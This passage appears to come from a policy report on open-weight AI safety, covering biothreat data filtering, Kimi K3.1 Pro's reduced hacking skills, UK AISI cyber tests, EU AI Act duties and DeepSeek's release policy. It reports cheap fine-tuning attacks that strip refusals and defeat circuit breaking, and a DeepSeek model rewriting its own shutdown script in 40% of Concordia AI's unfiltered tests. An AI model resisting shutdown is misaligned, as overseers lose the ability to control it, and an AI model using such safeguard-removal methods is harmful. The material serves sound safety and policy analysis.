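O'Brien and colleagues removed far more. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. To build the filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers related to biological threats. The simplest version removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier that tried to tell hazardous papers from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

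The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subjects than an unfiltered one, but did about as well on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on papers covering the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, one of the strongest older methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

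That last result is the best support so far for the built-in safety assumption, because the filtering kept working after ordinary fine-tuning and the builder didn't have to know about it.

Filtering might still make the model less useful to a clinic. The general tests left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous material. Those are also the subjects where the filter is most likely to have removed something useful, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model would give worse answers to a patient with a viral infection.

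### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well. Someone could therefore get around the filtering by connecting the model to a search tool that can find the information. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

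This failure is less alarming than it sounds, because the questions mostly tested reading comprehension. They were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could find the information without a model. A model could still help a novice a great deal by explaining a difficult paper or connecting several papers, but these questions didn't test that.

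They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, which comes to $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the hazardous-biology collection and tests they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But only one person has to assemble it, because that person could share the restored biology model, as people who make deepfakes already share their add-on files.

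The models were small, weren't trained to hold conversations, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original version of the main test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess without reading them, which makes their results more believable, but answering multiple-choice questions is still very different from doing laboratory work.

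Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and is less useful against general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

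### Moonshot trims Kimi's hacking skills

Hacking falls in between because it uses both specific facts about software flaws and the ordinary skills of a good programmer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights in November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises what Moonshot did about hacking. The company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this partly to security material in the general data and partly to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

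This intervention came much later in training than O'Brien and colleagues'. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already been pretrained. The removal applied to the later stages, so K3.1 Pro has had less practice at hacking but probably still has whatever K3 had learned about it from its original data.

Moonshot published a comparison of versions trained with and without the security material, which companies rarely do. In its in-house test, a model must turn recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel into working attacks, and it passes a task if it succeeds within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for K3 and for an open model from DeepSeek.

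| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |

General progress raised the new model's score far more than filtering lowered it. With the security material, the model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, to 47.7. Percentage points slightly understate the effect of filtering because scores have less room to rise near 100%, but the comparison also holds for odds. Filtering cut the model's odds of success by a factor of about 2.2, while the rest of the training raised them by a factor of about 8.5.

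An attacker could also make up the difference by trying again. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, 81% within three attempts would imply about 43% per attempt. The filtered model would then reach 89% with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth, which is more than the unfiltered version managed in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but the filtered model's handicap is still fairly easy to overcome.

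Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly due to chance. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, although a larger test could also produce them. If there were 21 tasks, filtering made a difference of only two, which could easily be chance. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Filtering may have done so little because a model that becomes a much better programmer also learns much of what hacking requires. In the gpt-oss study, when the model failed at hacking, the main reasons were that it managed its time badly and gave up too soon. Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to work through long programming tasks, which should correct those weaknesses.

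Removing more of the material could also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it.

### Independent tests of Kimi

Outside testers had already examined the previous model, Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3, running on the testers' own machines, was particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

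AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the new model with a hosted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the easiest, a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, which the models had to enter from outside, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither could break into the third network, which had no known weaknesses.

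Three successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Kimi and Mythos 5 could differ more than they seem to. The networks also had no staff or automatic systems responding to attacks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. But the attacks were cheap. Successful runs cost about $42 each, so if failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per break-in on the easiest network.

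These results show that the released model can carry out long attacks about as well as one of June's leading hosted models. They don't confirm Moonshot's 81%, because AISI didn't test whether the model can write new exploits. They also can't show what filtering achieved, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare.

Kimi also refused none of AISI's tasks. Moonshot reduced the model's capabilities but seems to have done little to make it refuse dangerous requests, though refusals might at least have discouraged casual users.

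### Why tests have to anticipate later tools

If AISI had found something much worse, Moonshot couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous abilities.

A test before release measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time, but people may use the weights for years. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with fairly basic software for browsing and running commands, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate software might have improved its results. OpenClaw appeared only three months later. Better software of that kind could help with some of the failures that limited gpt-oss at hacking, such as losing track of time on a long task, without changes to the weights.

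Training material can improve too. O'Brien and colleagues' defence depends on hazardous texts being hard to collect, but a later model might be able to write them. A releaser therefore needs a safety margin. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test where 75 would be dangerous, and new tools add 10 points a year. A company that hosts the model can retest it every few months and withdraw it in time. An open model can't be withdrawn, so its releaser would have to know on the first day that the score will reach 75 in eighteen months, and nobody can forecast such gains well.

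OpenAI's adversarial training helps with this problem because it simulates some of what attackers might do later, but it can't simulate methods that nobody has invented yet.

The risk from an open model also falls somewhat over time. Once a better open model comes out, attackers have less reason to use the old one, and people may have fixed many of the flaws it could help exploit. Being unable to withdraw a model therefore matters most when it is more capable than anything else people can download, and perhaps in biology, where societies can't fix their weaknesses as quickly as programmers can patch software.

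### The gap between open and closed models

Hosted models usually reach a dangerous level of ability before open ones do, which gives some warning. AISI estimated this gap by matching each new open model to an earlier hosted model that performed about as well. In July 2026 it put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

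The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert. On those tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched hosted models from February. The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

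The gap in capability is less reassuring given the difference in price. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on these networks, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. It occasionally refused a task, and AISI then asked again a few times.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the gap between hosted and open models seems to have held. People couldn't download it for almost two more weeks, which gave defenders extra time they could in principle have used. But the danger can grow even if the gap stays the same. In spring 2026, hosted models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and the open models that follow them a few months later are now much more capable than those of 2025.

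The estimate covers only hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI in general, based on other organisations' data. Neither figure measures how far open models trail in biology.

### The dispute over marginal risk

OpenAI and Moonshot both defended their releases partly by comparing them with models that already existed. The reasoning is that if an attacker can already download something just as useful, withholding another model protects nobody and deprives honest builders of its benefits. By Moonshot's own scores, filtering kept K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's open model, and the unfiltered version would have scored just above it, but each gap was only one task on a 21-task test.

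The answer depends heavily on which existing models count. According to Maier, Moonshot doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and it points out that K3.1 Pro is behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. Open models trail by four to seven months, so almost any of them would pass that test, and it can't do much to separate safe releases from dangerous ones.

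Hosted models are also a questionable baseline, because the companies that run them can watch for attacks and ban the attackers. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get by tricking the hosted model or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. That is reasonable for attackers who succeed, but it ignores the chance that the company's monitoring would stop them. Comparing an open model with other open models avoids this problem and sets a stricter standard.

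Test scores can't measure everything a release adds, either. CAISI found that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twenty times as often as Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, in the first month after each was released. Two models with the same score could add very different amounts of harm if one is cheaper to run and reaches twenty times as many people. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and mention ease of use and fine-tuning as factors they left out.

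They also share the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s concern that many small increases in risk can add up, and say that releasers should consider absolute risk (the total danger a model poses) as well as marginal risk. Considering only marginal risk also causes trouble when responsibility is shared. If two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would have changed nothing, yet together they made the danger possible.

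A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent both of these problems, but a company would sometimes have to hold back a useful model when an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible guide for one company that can't influence the others, but a poor basis for a rule that every company follows, because the rule changes what the others release.

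The disagreement may soon matter more, because AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted models during 2027. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the network with no known weaknesses in every run they completed. The first open model that can do the same would add greatly to the capabilities people can download, but it would pass Moonshot's test if a hosted model had been doing it for more than three months.

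## The European Union's rules for openly released AI tools

OpenAI and Moonshot AI chose which tests to run before publishing their models and which results to share. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes some of those decisions away from releasers. It divides responsibility among those who make the parts of an AI system, those who assemble them and those who use the result. Open releasers have lighter duties at almost every stage.

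*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the main open-source exemptions unchanged but postponed or softened several duties that builders would otherwise have had by now.

### The exemption for open-source systems

Most duties in the Act fall on a "provider" or a "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a clinic that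 builds a patient chatbot and uses it is both provider and deployer.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems (a defined group that includes some medical devices and programs that screen job applicants), practices that Article 5 bans, or systems under Article 50, which requires transparency about AI. Chatbots come under Article 50, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* points out, so the clinic can't rely on the exemption however open its code is. It has to make sure patients know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

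The exemption matters less than it sounds, because the Act imposes very little on systems outside those three groups. An open-source program that sorts holiday photos, for example, would have almost no obligations even without the exemption. The exemption also covers only systems, and separate rules apply to models. A file of weights is a model, which becomes part of a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface.

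### Tools and components

Suppose the clinic's chatbot were high-risk, perhaps because it decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the clinic and its suppliers would have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the clinic needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a volunteer who maintains such a library for searching the clinic's leaflets could lawfully refuse the clinic's requests for help. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages these suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limitations.

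This exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies that require a written agreement, and made breaches punishable by fines. It's hard to see how this requirement could work for gpt-oss-120b, which people download without telling OpenAI what they are building.

Article 25 also covers builders who change somebody else's system. If the clinic gives an ordinary chatbot a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the clinic becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the instructions may be enough, so a cautious provider has good reason to include it. This may leave the builders who most need a list of failure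 modes without a right to receive it.

### Open general-purpose models

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6.9-billion-weight models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, so they would fall below the line. Leading open models are well above it.

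Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they tested the model and what they found.
2. Give builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

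Open release removes duties 1 and 2. To qualify, a publisher must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. A company that lets people download its weights but forbids them to modify the model therefore still has both duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists an exemption in Article 54(6), under which publishers outside the EU needn't appoint a representative there, so a clinic with a question might have nobody in Europe to ask.

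The rules waive the duties that would have helped builders judge safety, and instructions for using a model do not replace the results of its safety tests. The remaining duties mostly help copyright holders.

The Act's relief for open models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing this risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that transparency and an open licence aren't sufficient reason to exempt such a model. Its provider must evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce risks across the EU, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. OpenAI's adversarial training of gpt-oss is a good example of a test that would help. For an open model, most of this work has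 to happen before release.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The clinic trained its model further on after-care leaflets, which could give it a model publisher's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only "in exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A builder who neither knows nor can estimate the original compute should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. These figures come from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but will guide enforcement.

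The clinic is nowhere near the threshold. If its model has 14 billion weights and it trains on 3 million tokens of questions and answers, it uses about

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower fallback threshold is about 130,000 times as high.

When builders train all of a model's weights, the number of weights cancels out of the compute comparison, so the rule's threshold is a third of the tokens used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous knowledge with about 300 million tokens, or 0.05% of their models' original training tokens. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama 2's refusals with one pass through a small public dataset. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed, and someone can remove a model's refusals while staying far below the threshold for becoming its provider.

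A single small model can have hundreds of fine-tuned versions, and a low threshold would require the maker of each one to write a copyright policy, which would do very little for safety. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) suggests looking instead at how much a model's behaviour has changed or whether somebody has repurposed it for a high-risk use. The paper treats the threshold as still largely undecided, although the Commission's figure had been public for almost a year. Its criteria fit the evidence on fine-tuning better than compute does, but a builder would have to test the model to find out whether the duty to document it applied.

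The threshold only decides who is the provider of the model. A clinic far below it is still the provider of its chatbot.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The rules for high-risk systems contain most of the Act's compulsory testing and were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A chatbot that goes online before the relevant date generally stays outside the high-risk rules until somebody significantly changes its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

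Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. Software used solely for convenience or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. A bot that books appointments is probably not a safety component. One that advises a feverish patient might be, but its high-risk status would also depend on whether medical-device law covers it and requires an outside assessment.

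The change to Article 4 matters more for builders' skill. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Digital Omnibus justifies this partly by the burden on smaller companies. That's a fair concern, but smaller companies are also the least likely to have someone who understands the system.

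A stricter change took effect on 2 December 2026, when Article 5 began to ban systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can predictably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". Open-source systems are not exempt. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to respond, but only in ways that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, so it presumably won't have to recall copies it can't reach.

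Much will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Someone making a deepfake with Stable Diffusion may only need to load a small add-on file, which takes little skill but changes what the model can draw. The ban also doesn't apply to someone who makes pictures of a coworker at home, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use. The coworker would have to rely on criminal law, or on national laws that let people protect their privacy and image.

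### Security duties and liability for defects

Two other laws cover software more generally. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the digital products they sell. It mostly exempts volunteers who write free software without making money from it, but it creates a role, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that support free software over the long term and intend it for commercial use.

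A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that it is involved in development, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It faces no fines. Because stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, they may not attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. OpenClaw's nonprofit foundation would probably be a steward, since companies such as Microsoft build products on its code. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. The other main duties, including those of stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

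A manufacturer that puts free components in its product must check them with due care. The clinic probably isn't a manufacturer under this law, because it runs its chatbot itself and doesn't sell it.

The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that anyone was careless, and it explicitly covers software and AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds that software into a commercial product and a defect in it injures someone, the company is liable rather than the volunteer who wrote the software. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services might not qualify for the exemption, because a court could treat the release as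 commercial activity.

A private clinic's chatbot might tell a patient with an infected wound to wait until Monday, because a free software library retrieved the wrong leaflet. The patient could then have a claim against the clinic, or against a contractor who sold it the chatbot, but not against the library's unpaid author.

### Who owes what for the clinic's chatbot

| Who | Duties in December 2026 | Further duties |
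|---|---|---|
| Volunteer library author | None under these laws | None, though a foundation supporting the library may have a steward's duties |
| Publisher of an open general-purpose model | Copyright policy and training summary | Testing and risk reduction if the model poses systemic risk; written agreements with makers of high-risk systems when those rules apply |
| Fine-tuner | None as a model provider below the one-third threshold | A model provider's duties for the changes, above the threshold |
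| Clinic | Make clear that patients are talking to AI; support staff's AI literacy | Testing, documentation and human oversight if the chatbot is high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028; possible liability for injuries from defects |

If the chatbot only explains after-care leaflets and isn't high-risk, nobody in this table has to test the finished system. The library author may have tested the library, and the model's publisher probably tested the original model but doesn't have to give the clinic the results. The fine-tuner doesn't have to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The clinic must make clear that the chatbot is a machine, but the AI Act doesn't require the clinic to test the chatbot's answers before putting it into use.

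Other laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law applies because the chatbot handles health information, but a privacy assessment won't reveal bad advice about wound dressings. Medical-device law could require much more if the chatbot assesses symptoms. The gap is widest for chatbots that clinics regard as purely informational, even though patients may still ask them about chest pain.

### Can the builder judge the system's safety?

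This division of duties relies on a version of the skill assumption, that a builder who knows what a system is for can also judge whether it is safe. The assumption is right that the builder knows the use. A library author can't foresee whether someone will use the code in a clinic or a video game, and only the clinic's staff know which patients will write to its chatbot and who is on duty to answer an alarm.

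Duties could also drive volunteers away. Suppose 10,000 builders of high-risk systems use a library, and its unpaid author must spend two hours on a written agreement with each of them. That would take 20,000 hours, more than ten years of full-time work. The author would sensibly withdraw the library or forbid its use in high-risk systems, and builders might replace it with their own code that nobody else checks.

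Teichmann assesses the Act by four principles: duties should go to whoever controls the system, can foresee the harm, benefits from the system and can reduce the risk. The first three point mainly to the clinic, which controls the finished chatbot, knows its patients and benefits from using it. But the clinic is often not the party most able to reduce the risk. Teichmann says deployers typically can't probe a model for bias or hidden weaknesses, and treat it as a given component. He thinks a small company that fine-tunes an open model might reasonably document the model's limits, test it for its narrow use and leave improving the model itself to the original provider.

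The evidence on developers suggests that even the narrow test may be too hard for many small builders. Experienced programmers sometimes thought their insecure encryption was secure, and a clinic that writes 40 test questions can't reliably detect a tripling of harmful answers. Builders also need information from the model's provider to know what to test. The Act gives them a right to that information unless the model is open and poses no systemic risk, but small builders have good reasons to choose open models.

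Teichmann defends the lighter rules for open models by arguing that their publishers give up control over later use. That lack of control is a good reason not to make publishers monitor every clinic that uses their models, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from documentation, since they know their own test results before release. Written agreements and individual support also cost more with every new user, whereas a publisher can write up its tests once for a million builders. The case for exempting volunteers is therefore strong for duties that grow with the number of users but fairly weak for a single document, at least when the publisher is a large company.

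Liability gives builders a reason to be careful, but it can't make them competent. In the earlier "dangerous valley" example, the clinic bore 20 of the 100 units of harm from a failure and launched if it estimated the chance of failure at below 50%. If compensation claims raised its share to 60 units, that limit would fall to about 17%, but a clinic that badly underestimated the chance of failure could still launch.

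Some of the testing could be shared. The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes under the Cyber Resilience Act in which developers, users or outsiders check whether free software meets the security requirements. A similar programme for AI could test a popular open model before and after common kinds of fine-tuning and publish the results. The clinic would still have to test the chatbot on its own patients' questions, but it would know which weaknesses to look for.

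## DeepSeek's release conditions and the 2026 debate over open weights

The EU requires publishers to test open models only if the models pose systemic risk. Otherwise, companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to publish. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for letting people download its best models, published a 12-page summary of the release conditions it would set itself. This was a big change from a year earlier, when Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company didn't appear to have tested its v3.2 model for safety before releasing it.

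### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy covers four kinds of risk. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes the first three as large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and persuasion or deception to influence large groups or powerful decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (2026), this includes a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals or building other AI systems on its own.

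For each risk, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the available precautions reduce the danger enough. It assesses hosted use and open release separately, so a model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's website may not be safe enough to release for download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because those filters stay on its servers.

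The journalist 程 (2026) describes the three levels in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek assigns a level in each risk area by comparing the new model with other companies' models.

| Level | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Analysis against "red lines", strict precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
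| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek's red lines mark dangers that it considers unacceptable. The company bases them on a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The five red lines cover four areas, and each takes into account where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it and which abilities would help them. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after precautions.

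Grading each area separately is sensible because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best available at hacking. DeepSeek also prefers precautions that keep working after release, which rules out relying on server filters and favours methods such as removing hazardous training data.

### An imagined model

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model, tests it without filters, and scores its abilities from 0 to 100. The policy sets no numerical limits, so the figures here are invented.

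| Risk area | Best open model | Best hosted model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 86 | L3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 60 | 75 | 64 | L2 |
| Manipulation | 55 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 38 | L1 |

The model scores below the best open model on manipulation and loss of control, so those areas need only the usual assessment. Its biology score requires a red-line analysis, and DeepSeek must consider releasing the model in stages. Its cyber score could block release altogether. If DeepSeek's experts think a model would cross the red line at about 95, they have to decide whether a nine-point margin is enough. If better agent software adds ten points a year, that margin will last about eleven months, while people may keep the weights for much longer.

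If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could also offer the model only through its own servers if the model passes the separate assessment for hosted use.

A model's level can also change while the model stays the same. If a rival launches a hosted model that scores 92 at hacking, DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 88, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is as close to the red line as before. This is the weakness of judging releases by marginal risk. DeepSeek partly allows for it by also recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk, but the levels depend only on comparisons with other models.

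A small difference in scores could change a model's level. If DeepSeek's levels had applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a single task on Moonshot's hacking test could have determined whether it was L1 or L2.

Comparing a new model with hosted ones may be difficult too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. If testers count refusals as failures, a hosted model looks less able than it is, and DeepSeek would place its own models at L3 too readily, though that would at least be a cautious mistake.

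### Who decides, and who can check

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The policy also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But every permanent member works for DeepSeek, which benefits from releasing good models. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

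Each release is supposed to come with a model card that lists the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarises the results and explains the decision to publish. An advantage of open release is that outsiders can download the weights and repeat many of the tests, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. The safety margin for an L3 model is harder to check because DeepSeek records it internally and, as ChinaTechNews points out, hasn't promised to publish the full analysis.

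DeepSeek commissioned an outside organization, Concordia AI, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the results came out in November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia's tests without the company's filters, compared with 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have understated the rate for people who download the weights by a factor of more than three. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar findings from a Chinese safety group, which also found stronger safety controls than in earlier models.

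It isn't clear whether the policy is still in force. 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, the day after publication, but gave no reason. DeepSeek may have been correcting it, or may have had second thoughts. The company can change or drop the policy at any time, since nobody outside it can enforce the terms.

The levels do little for the clinic with the patient chatbot, because none of the four risks covers a model that gives bad advice about wound dressings. The model card should help more, since it has to describe the model's intended uses and known limitations. EU law doesn't always require this information for open models.

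### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a broader system in which a model's openness depends on how well its developer can demonstrate its safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded agreed danger thresholds but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting without access to the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any kind of open release.

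DeepSeek first considers whether a model is more capable than its rivals, whereas Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a release is safe enough. They suggest that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a safety case, which states exactly what is safe about the model and gives evidence for each claim. For the imagined model, the developer might claim that a novice with the weights couldn't break into a typical hospital network. Testers could try to disprove this claim, and the release of a stronger rival wouldn't affect whether it was true.

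Common thresholds would also make it harder for one company to publish what another considers too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic warned might help people make weapons, and an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is weaker than they suggest because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, as they partly acknowledge. Anthropic also let people use Opus 4, though it didn't publish the weights.

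The institutes would need outside specialists to set good thresholds. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that making such weapons still took a lot of biological expertise. But the National Academies report focused on specialised design tools and reached less alarming conclusions, while the RAND report focused on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A threshold based on only one of the reports could miss risks raised in the other.

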